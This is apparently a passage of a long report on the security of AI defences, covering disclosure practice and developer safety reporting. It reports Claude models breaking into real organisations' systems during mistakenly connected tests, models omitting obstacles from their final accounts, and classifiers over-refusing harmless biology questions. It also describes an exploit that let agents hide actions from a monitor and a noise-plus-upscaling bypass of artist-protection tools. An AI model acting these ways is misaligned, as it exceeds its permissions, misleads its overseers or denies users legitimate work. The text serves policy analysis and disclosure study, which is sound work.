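Even a defence that works well on its own surface leaves the others open. A hospital's chatbot might have ten: the training data, the base model it bought, users' prompts, uploaded files, web pages it reads, the filter, the tools it can operate, stored conversations, software libraries and staff accounts. Suppose each has a 95% chance of holding for a year and they fail independently. The chance that all ten hold is:

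0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a system has ten attack surfaces, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding for the year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fails. For all ten to hold with a probability of 95%, each would need to hold with a probability of about 99.5%. Perfecting one surface while the other nine stay at 95% raises the chance that all ten hold only from 60% to 63%.

Real surfaces aren't independent. If they fail only through a single shared mistake, such as a stolen administrator's password, they all fail together, and the chance that everything holds could be as high as 95%. If no two ever fail in the same year, that chance drops to 50%. Any other pattern falls between these two figures, so independence matters less here than the number of surfaces. The 95% itself is much more doubtful, because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try, and testing against old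 attacks can't establish it.

### What partial protection is worth

One could reply that security rarely depends on perfect protection. A lock that a burglar can pick in ten minutes still stops most burglars. A certificate with a small radius still rules out some attacks, and a filter that experts can beat may stop everyone else. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial guarantees improve security, and they give no example of a deployer who neglected other protections because of a certificate.

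There is good evidence that a partial defence can make an attack harder. In Waheed and colleagues' backdoor experiment, an attacker facing differential privacy needed up to fifty times as many poisoned records for a reliable attack. Someone who can slip a few dozen records into a dataset may be unable to add thousands.

For language models, the study of twelve defences is more compatible with this reply than its success rates suggest. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. They describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they also think a defence that falls to a day of computing on a cluster of processors shouldn't count as secure. Encryption also only makes attacks harder, but it makes them too hard for any current technology.

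The evidence for adding more layers is weaker. Filters multiply each other's protection only if they fail independently, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still got past a model protected by several filters. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users and that newer models seem harder to attack, but they say this is progress against typical attacks and the worst case has barely improved. Complicated systems with secret parts are also harder for outsiders to test, so some of the apparent gain may come from less outside testing.

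Making attacks harder also helps more when each attacker has to repeat the work. Someone who wants to poison a different model must plant thousands of records again. A jailbreak may take an expert weeks to find, but once it is online, anyone can copy it until the developer blocks it.

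## How computer security discloses flaws, and what carries over to AI defences

Someone who finds a way past a chatbot's filter has to decide whom to tell and when, knowing that anyone can copy the method once it is public. Coordinated disclosure is the standard routine for flaws in ordinary software, and it works because the vendor can usually send users a patch before the details come out. But a broken AI defence often has no patch, and sometimes there is no vendor. An early private warning is still useful, but a long wait before publication may only leave users trusting a defence that doesn't work.

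### From finding to identifier

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found one in Google's own Pixel 10 phones. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the case, which followed the usual steps:

1. **Finding.** The team discovered that an ordinary program could use the driver of a video chip to write to the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. They built a working attack to show that this mattered.
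2. **Private report.** They told Google's Android team in November 2025. Such a report gives a detailed technical description and states when the details will become public, as Project Zero (2019) explains in its answers to common questions.
3. **Triage.** The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and decides how soon to deal with it.
4. **Fix.** The Android team had a patch out in February 2026, 71 days after the report.
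5. **Deadline.** If the patch had taken more than 90 days, Project Zero could have published the details without it.
6. **Publication.** The finder publishes the details, so that users can judge their exposure and other developers can look for the same mistake.
7. **Identifier.** The flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, often before publication. The Pixel attack also used a flaw in an audio decoder, CVE-2025-54957. With that number, a hospital can check whether its own phones still have the flaw.

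Disclosure deadlines are about to get much shorter. Google Project Zero changed its rules in November 2026 because language models help attackers find flaws faster, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic, whose models now find many flaws in other people's software, announced shorter deadlines the same week and sets them out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI chose to leave its timelines open in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025).

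| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in December 2026 | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| OpenAI | None fixed (policy of June 2025) | – |

Until November, Project Zero also waited 30 days after a patch before publishing, to give users time to install it. Under this *90+30 policy*, the details of a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. The team dropped the wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch, so it and Project Zero disagree about how useful the delay is.

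Few vendors are ready for a 30-day deadline. By 3 November, Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed fix times for 57 flaws reported in 2026. The median was 42 days, and vendors fixed only 19 of the flaws within 30. The true median is probably longer, because another 44 reports were still open and six had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

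### Full, coordinated and withheld disclosure

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers shared the flaws they found on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Some favoured full disclosure, which means telling everyone all the details at once. Users learn of the danger immediately and the vendor can't ignore it, but attackers also learn of it before anyone has a patch. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but keeps the threat of publication.

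The threat of disclosure seems to make vendors release patches sooner, since a vendor that expects the finder to stay silent has less reason to hurry. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

A finder can also withhold a flaw indefinitely, which protects users only until someone else finds it. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each month of finding the same flaw. The chance that they find it during a 90-day wait is about 14%, which many people would accept in exchange for a patch. Over three years, the chance is 84%. If language models raise the monthly chance to 30%, the chance over even a 90-day wait is about 66%.

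Nobody has published the real monthly figure, but it is probably rising. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. Some of the increase must come from more people sending reports, but it still means that several people often find the same flaw. Hackaday reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, treats any flaw found by AI as already public.

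Shorter deadlines have drawbacks too. Vendors told Project Zero that they might have to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones, and that those who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers of software "are just going to burn out and give up", as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Many of these maintainers are volunteers. To reduce the burden on them, Anthropic sends a suggested patch with the report where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

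### A broken AI defence at each step

A program that lets a stranger write to the kernel's memory fairly clearly has a flaw, but it is harder to tell when a filter has one. If a vendor states that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, a tester who gets one prompt through has found nothing the vendor didn't already admit. The result is worth reporting if the same prompt works every time, or if rewording it usually defeats the filter. A useful report therefore has to include how often the attack works and the number of attempts.

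A flaw in a chatbot's filter can be reported privately to the filter's owner, but a training method usually has no owner. Masks could defeat the rectangle defence for face recognisers, for example, but even its developers couldn't have warned every user, because they had no way of knowing who had downloaded the code.

During triage, the vendor has to reproduce the failure, which can be difficult because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Filters may also differ between Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' software that uses Claude. If a report names only the model, an engineer may test the wrong product and conclude that the attack doesn't work.

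**Fix.** A vendor can quickly block one jailbreak by adding it to a filter, but the attacker can reword it. A deeper fix requires more training, which can have side effects such as making the model refuse more harmless requests. The new training also doesn't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Vendors of language software may also decline to act. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a case in which researchers reported that invisible characters in a text could mislead several commercial language models. They received little response, and most of the vendors didn't fix the problem at the time.

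A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense if a patch is likely within that time. If nobody knows how to fix the defence, waiting leaves users relying on it for 90 days without making them any safer. The wait can also be too short, as when a jailbreak works on every chatbot built on a popular model. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) advises companies to decide in advance how long to wait when a flaw affects "every API consumer", meaning every business that has built something on the model.

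A CVE number usually refers to particular versions of a product, so users can check whether theirs is affected. A weakness in adversarial training affects every model trained that way, and products that use those models may not mention the method. A CVE number for the weakness would help researchers refer to the same problem, but a hospital couldn't use it to find out whether its classifier was affected.

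### Which vendors accept reports

A researcher who does find a vendor may have no way to report a flaw to it. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them, taken from lists compiled by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, web search results and the companies' own sites, and found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%), two of which may have shut down.

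Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. They make up 29% of the 168 with a reporting channel, so at most companies that accept reports, researchers have to guess whether a broken AI defence counts.

The companies that did mention AI were much more willing to hear about some problems than others:

| Kind of problem | How often policies counted it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
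| Copying of a model | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 17% |

This order makes sense to a security team. A company whose model is copied has lost something and knows whom to blame, but it is harder to say what broke when someone talks a chatbot into writing an insult. The order also means that jailbreaks and harmful output, the failures most relevant to safety training, are among those that policies most often exclude. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the same companies and found that most concerned content safety.

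A company may exclude a problem from its security programme but still handle it elsewhere. Google, for example, sends some excluded content problems to a different team. The study covers only public documents, and a company without a policy may still answer an email.

Piao and colleagues also sorted the companies into 46 "proactive" ones that explain which AI reports they want, 115 "silent" ones and 103 "restrictive" ones. The "restrictive" label is a little harsh because it covers the 96 companies with no reporting channel as well as those that reject AI reports. Only about seven companies can therefore have rejected AI reports in writing. Most of the 96 may be young companies that haven't set up a channel yet.

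Companies with a reporting channel also differ in what they let a reporter say afterwards. In 2023, OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* asked researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Google has moved towards openness, and will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of at least $10,000, 30 days after the flaw is fixed. This rule does not cover flaws that remain unfixed.

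### One report for many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a reporting system meant for flaws that affect several companies at once. They first compared 12 existing systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. The forms had 7 to 53 fields and classified harms differently. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public. Vendors need to know this to decide how urgent a flaw is.

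Suppose a tester finds a passage of text that gets past the filters of chatbots from three companies. At present, the tester has to find and fill in three forms, and the companies have little reason to pass the report on to a competitor. With FLARE-AI, the tester fills in one:

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs the tester to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such evidence can be a crime.
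2. The other two answers determine what the form asks next. The tester would get questions about attackers. Someone reporting that a medical chatbot refuses harmless questions would not.
3. Six fields are compulsory, and the tester can fill in up to 30, including the model's version and how they reached it.
4. The system suggests recipients based on the models named, and the tester chooses among dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tester can also just download the report and send it privately.

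The form accepts a wide range of problems. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Over-refusal, leaks of training data and defences that fail under attack would all fit. This wider scope is an improvement on policies that accept only security flaws.

FLARE-AI doesn't solve the problem of methods that have no owner. It chooses recipients based on the product the reporter names, so it can route a report about a chatbot but not one about adversarial training in general. The reporter would still have to find out who uses the method.

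Sending a report of an unfixed flaw to many recipients also makes a leak more likely. If 20 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. FLARE-AI stores no reports itself, which removes one target for thieves, but it can't control what recipients do with the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit collections of unfixed flaws.

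Forty-nine experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were consulted on the system, and several organisations have promised to connect to it. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which led to changes in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes.

### Whether publication helps defenders

Even with perfect reporting channels, someone has to decide whether to publish. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that researchers in AI have borrowed their answer from software too readily. They compare what a publication does for people who would misuse the knowledge and for people who would prevent the misuse. For both groups, it matters whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they are able to use it. For defenders, three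 more things matter:

- how much effort they can put into finding a solution
- whether an effective solution exists
- how easily they can spread it to everyone who needs it

Software does well on the last two. Most flaws have a patch, and a vendor can send it to a million computers overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same. If a paper makes it easier to generate convincing fake text, for instance, no patch can stop readers from believing it.

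They were writing about AI research in general, but their list also fits broken defences. An attacker needs no skill to paste a published jailbreak into a chatbot, and defenders may have no lasting fix. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least block that one prompt for everyone within hours, but the owner of a downloaded model can't block it on other people's copies. Publishing the exact text of a working jailbreak therefore favours attackers more when the model has been downloaded.

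The case against secrecy goes back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the design. People now call the mistake of relying on secrecy "security by obscurity". Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can help, since an attacker who doesn't know how a system works first has to find out. They object to relying on it alone, because a secret design gets less outside testing, so its flaws last longer, and its owner may feel safer than they are.

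Hall and colleagues argue for publishing attacks because the weakness is in the system whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, and because publication teaches other designers what to avoid. They report broad agreement in computer security on this principle but more varied views on how to apply it. The consensus that Cullen and colleagues cited to justify publishing their attack on certificates therefore exists, but it doesn't settle particular cases.

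If Nasr and colleagues had not disclosed that they broke twelve language-model defences, buyers would have kept believing the original test results and designers would have kept building similar defences. The disclosure helped attackers less than it seems, because the team mostly adapted general methods that had long been known.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the finder separates the fact that a defence fails from the details of how to break it. A hospital needs to know that a filter misses 95% of adapted attacks so that it can limit what the chatbot may do, but it doesn't need the prompts used in those attacks. Other researchers need the prompts, or at least the method, to check the claim. A finder could publish the failure rate at once and give the working prompts to the vendor and to researchers who ask.

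This compromise has two weaknesses. Telling people that a simple attack exists often gives them much of what they need to find it. The compromise also lets the finder or the vendor decide which researchers may see the evidence, and a vendor with a reputation to protect may be slow to approve its critics.

### The rules at conferences

The NeurIPS code of ethics says that authors should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The rule sets no deadline, and it assumes that the system has an owner with a procedure. More than a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied had no such procedure. Where a company does have one, the rule could give it more power than is usual in computer security, because the procedure may forbid publication until the company agrees. An author who publishes anyway could be penalised, since NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for breaches of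 the code.

By contrast, the committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, expects authors in its recent calls for papers to avoid needless harm to users and, where possible, to protect them. It regards telling the vendor about a flaw 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with an author's duties, and wants longer delays only in exceptional cases. Authors must explain in the submitted paper what they have done or plan to do about the flaw, though they can submit the paper before they tell the vendor.

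The security conference's rule transfers better to AI defences than the NeurIPS rule because it is based on protecting users. A researcher who has broken a method with no owner can still consider what would protect the people relying on it, and might decide to publish at once and write to the largest known users. The NeurIPS rule gives that researcher no guidance. But the period of 45 to 90 days is meant for software, and the security committee's preference for telling vendors first assumes that the vendor can do something useful in that time.

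### Weaknesses in Glaze

Glaze is a case where the vendor can't repair the damage. Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released this free tool for artists in 2023. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that an image generator trained on the picture should learn the wrong style. Fawkes, the tool against face recognition, comes from the same laboratory and relies on much the same idea.

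In June 2024, Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against imitators using low-effort methods. One method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through an upscaler, an ordinary program for enlarging and sharpening images. They asked people to compare the resulting imitations with imitations made from unprotected pictures, and concluded that an imitator could easily get around all three tools.

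The researchers told the makers of the tools about the attack before publishing it, so that the makers could decide what was best for existing users. This followed the form of coordinated disclosure. The Glaze team responded as a software vendor would, by releasing an updated version meant to resist the attack better.

The update could protect only pictures that artists had not yet posted. As with Fawkes, it couldn't protect copies that other people had already downloaded. This reverses the usual argument for delaying disclosure. When a software vendor asks for 90 days, the delay makes users safer because the patch will reach them. An artist who trusted Glaze and posted a new picture during a similar delay would have exposed it permanently.

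The two sides gave artists different advice. Hönig and colleagues warned that such tools create a false sense of security and urged people to look for other protection. Zhao's team had told users from early on that Glaze wasn't a permanent solution and that future methods might overcome it. They maintained it was still worth using because it makes imitation harder and more expensive.

Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. An artist who has to post work online to find customers loses little by using Glaze first. But an artist who would otherwise have kept a picture offline needs to know that simple, widely available methods could remove the protection. If told only that a tool "isn't permanent", that artist could easily assume it will work for some years. It would have been more useful to warn that the tool might fail now, against someone with no special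 skill.

Publishing the attack did show imitators how to carry it out, but it consisted mostly of steps that anyone who edits images might try, so the harm was probably small compared with the benefit to artists deciding what to post. The balance would be different for an attack that took experts months to develop and that no one else was likely to find soon.

### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

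Even security researchers don't follow one rule for every flaw. In 2026, AI models found several weaknesses in cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI differed greatly in how much they published.

On 28 July, Anthropic published a weakness that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The weakness cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The next day, HAWK's designers withdrew it from a US competition to choose new standards. HAWK was still a candidate, so publication put few people at risk and kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

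Anthropic was more cautious with its four lattice papers, which concern standards already coming into use. It showed them to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*.

Word of the papers leaked during the two-week private stage. On 26 November, *Nature* ran an article about a rumoured breakthrough. Three days later, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to thezvi. By then people were speculating that AI had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption that the papers weren't about. Knodel wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. That is good advice, but a disclosure plan that depends on everyone following it isn't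 very robust.

The other findings affected cryptography already in use, and the companies published almost nothing about them. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI had found weaknesses in some current methods, but did not name the methods. They saw no immediate, widespread threat and urged a faster move to newer standards. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they gave no date for doing so later.

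On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common standard that the agencies hadn't named. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The public has been warned of the weakness but not told the details. This may be the right choice here, because users can act on the warning without the details by moving to the newer standards, which the companies say don't share the weakness.

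The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the assurance that there is no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers could read the proofs in the lattice papers and explain why the standards were safe. With the later statements, outsiders can only trust the companies and the government. Eurasia Review suggests that independent groups issue short, dated updates that separate what is known from what must stay confidential, and say whether anyone needs to act.

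Some people wanted the companies to slow down such research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who worked on the proof about undetectable backdoors, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing makes cryptography stronger. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few companies.

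In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite her to defend their continued testing. Her argument supports that, but it also implies a limit to what their secrecy can achieve. If rivals are likely to make the same discovery, hiding the method gives users time to switch, but the companies can't know how much. Their timetable suggests they don't expect it to be long.

The same approach would work less well for a broken AI defence. A bank that learns its encryption is weak can adopt a published replacement that experts have spent years attacking. Chatbot filters have no such standard replacement, and a bank that learns only that its filter is weak can't tell whether to change the filter, restrict the chatbot or switch it off.

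## What AI developers report about their own safeguards

Developers can see things that outside testers can't, such as the log of what a filter blocked or an error in a training run. They publish some of this in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards, and some in longer risk reports, which cover several months and most of a company's models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described ways in which their safeguards had failed or might fail. They tend to be vaguer about the safeguards' downsides for users, and most of the rules that now apply to them don't require them to report these.

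### Safeguards that failed or got weaker

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It makes eight claims to support the conclusion that the risk is low, then lists four ways the company could be wrong. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger, and they may recognise tests more often than they appear to. Bad behaviour that occurs only in certain situations may also be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is an odd choice of reviewer because the argument concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

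*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for people in computer security, reports Anthropic's admission that its classifiers for dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". thezvi describes other admissions in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

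Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that the company's first search for incidents missed one. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

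Anthropic reported the size and method of this search, so readers can see its limits. Claude never reviewed the other 98% of the transcripts, and finding four known cases again is only a small test of whether the search works.

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability, or how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", but a customer can't tell from that phrase how much the monitoring adds to the price.

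In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. People who give an agent a task often read only its final account, so such an omission can easily mislead them.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A company that runs the models in its own software presumably has to write such instructions itself. The comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't show whether safety training caused the change.

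Google was also open about the accidental training penalty described earlier, but its figures don't show how often Argon itself takes a shortcut without mentioning it.

A company can also publish a candid report and carry on much as before. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's system card, until he resigned this autumn. He wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. This is one former employee's opinion, but few people were better placed to compare the reports with what the company did.

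### What the safeguards cost users

OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks that ask for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters may catch some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

A security consultant who tests clients' networks would also want to know how often Astra refuses legitimate work. In its safety overview, OpenAI says the model got better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That claim covers difficult requests in general, and OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for figures. The consultant can't tell from the claim whether Astra now refuses more or less network-testing work.

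Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been franker about side effects, though in an online reply to a critic rather than a safety report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints the reply. Amodei writes that missing very few dangerous biology requests means blocking a significant number of harmless ones, despite months of work on the classifiers. He says biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are, and competitors use this to sell more permissive models. He counts this among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. Biologists whose work is blocked also bear part of that sacrifice, and he gives no figure for how often that happens.

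Some false alarms are unavoidable when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 in every million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. For every million questions, it would block about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer tightened the filter to catch the remaining dangerous questions, it might block thousands more harmless ones. That could well be worth it to prevent a biological attack, but nobody outside the company can judge whether it is without the real rates.

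Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised other developers in November to count both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In Anthropic's example, a model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but would leave people in a crisis without help.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

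In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, assessing the evidence as the company presented it, and had no wider access to its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

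Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

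METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work, and it goes out of date quickly because models keep getting more capable. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading the omitted examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version therefore got too favourable a picture of this safeguard. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, and one case can't show that developers usually withhold whatever makes them look bad.

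In May, METR had already reached a similar verdict on the February edition of the report. In that edition, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey about how the model was used. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

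The August edition also had a section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It would be accurate to say that METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, but that summary would leave out most of what a deployer needs to know.

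### Why developers withhold evidence, and who sees it

A detailed account of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this.

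Developers also worry about competitors. When METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

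McCandlish's argument is about what makes AI research faster, and it applies poorly to the harms of safeguards. If a company's biology filter blocks 3% of harmless questions, a rival can't use that number to build a more powerful model, and an attacker would learn very little from it. The rival could use it in an advertisement, which gives the company a reason to withhold it, but withholding it doesn't protect the public.

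Reviewers with private access can partly make up for evidence the public can't see by reporting whether it supports the company's claims. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

Access is increasing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, with no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report. The terms of four arrangements from 2026 differ considerably:

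| What the reviewers examined | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the reviewers being free to say so |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | A full review, subject to a veto that Anthropic didn't use |
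| Automated research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | A review that Anthropic could redact, with METR free to say so |
| Anthropic's risks, by METR's embedded staff, from October | Nearly everything its own risk team can use | Risk analysis, with no veto |

It is useful for a reviewer to be free to say that something was redacted, even if they can't reveal what it was. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, and people who read the public summary can't tell how much of the bad news they are missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By contrast, it opens with a statement from METR that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing further that mattered to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can rely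 on this without seeing the withheld material.

Some people doubt METR's independence because it needs the companies' cooperation. Mother Jones points out that each company decides what access to give, and that METR is far less independent than the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it. During work on METR's November report, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author, who declined. METR's updated policy would now require someone in that position to step aside. METR takes no money from AI companies, but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. Even so, METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence in all three reviews, which is at least some sign of independence.

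A larger gap is that none of the reviewers in the reviews described here set out to count the harmless questions that a filter blocks. They look at whether AI might escape control, sabotage its developer's work or speed up AI research.

### What the rules require

Private review is still voluntary, but developers now have some legal duties to report on their safeguards. The laws are mainly about catastrophes, so they usually cover harm from a safeguard only if that harm makes a catastrophe more likely.

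| Rule | Asks how well safeguards work? | Asks what harm they cause? | Who sees the answer | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | Partly, under "limitations" | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Possible fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | The public, with redactions; the state sees summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
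| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No | The public, with redactions, and a state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House commitments | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come | The outside auditors; beyond them it is unclear | The commitments are voluntary and carry no fine of their own |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring developers to report the side effects of safeguards. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, companies that sign must send the AI Office a report on each such model. The report must compare the model's risks with and without safeguards and describe each safeguard's limitations. One limitation the code gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour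 harder to spot later. A developer that found its training had taught a model to hide shortcuts should therefore report this.

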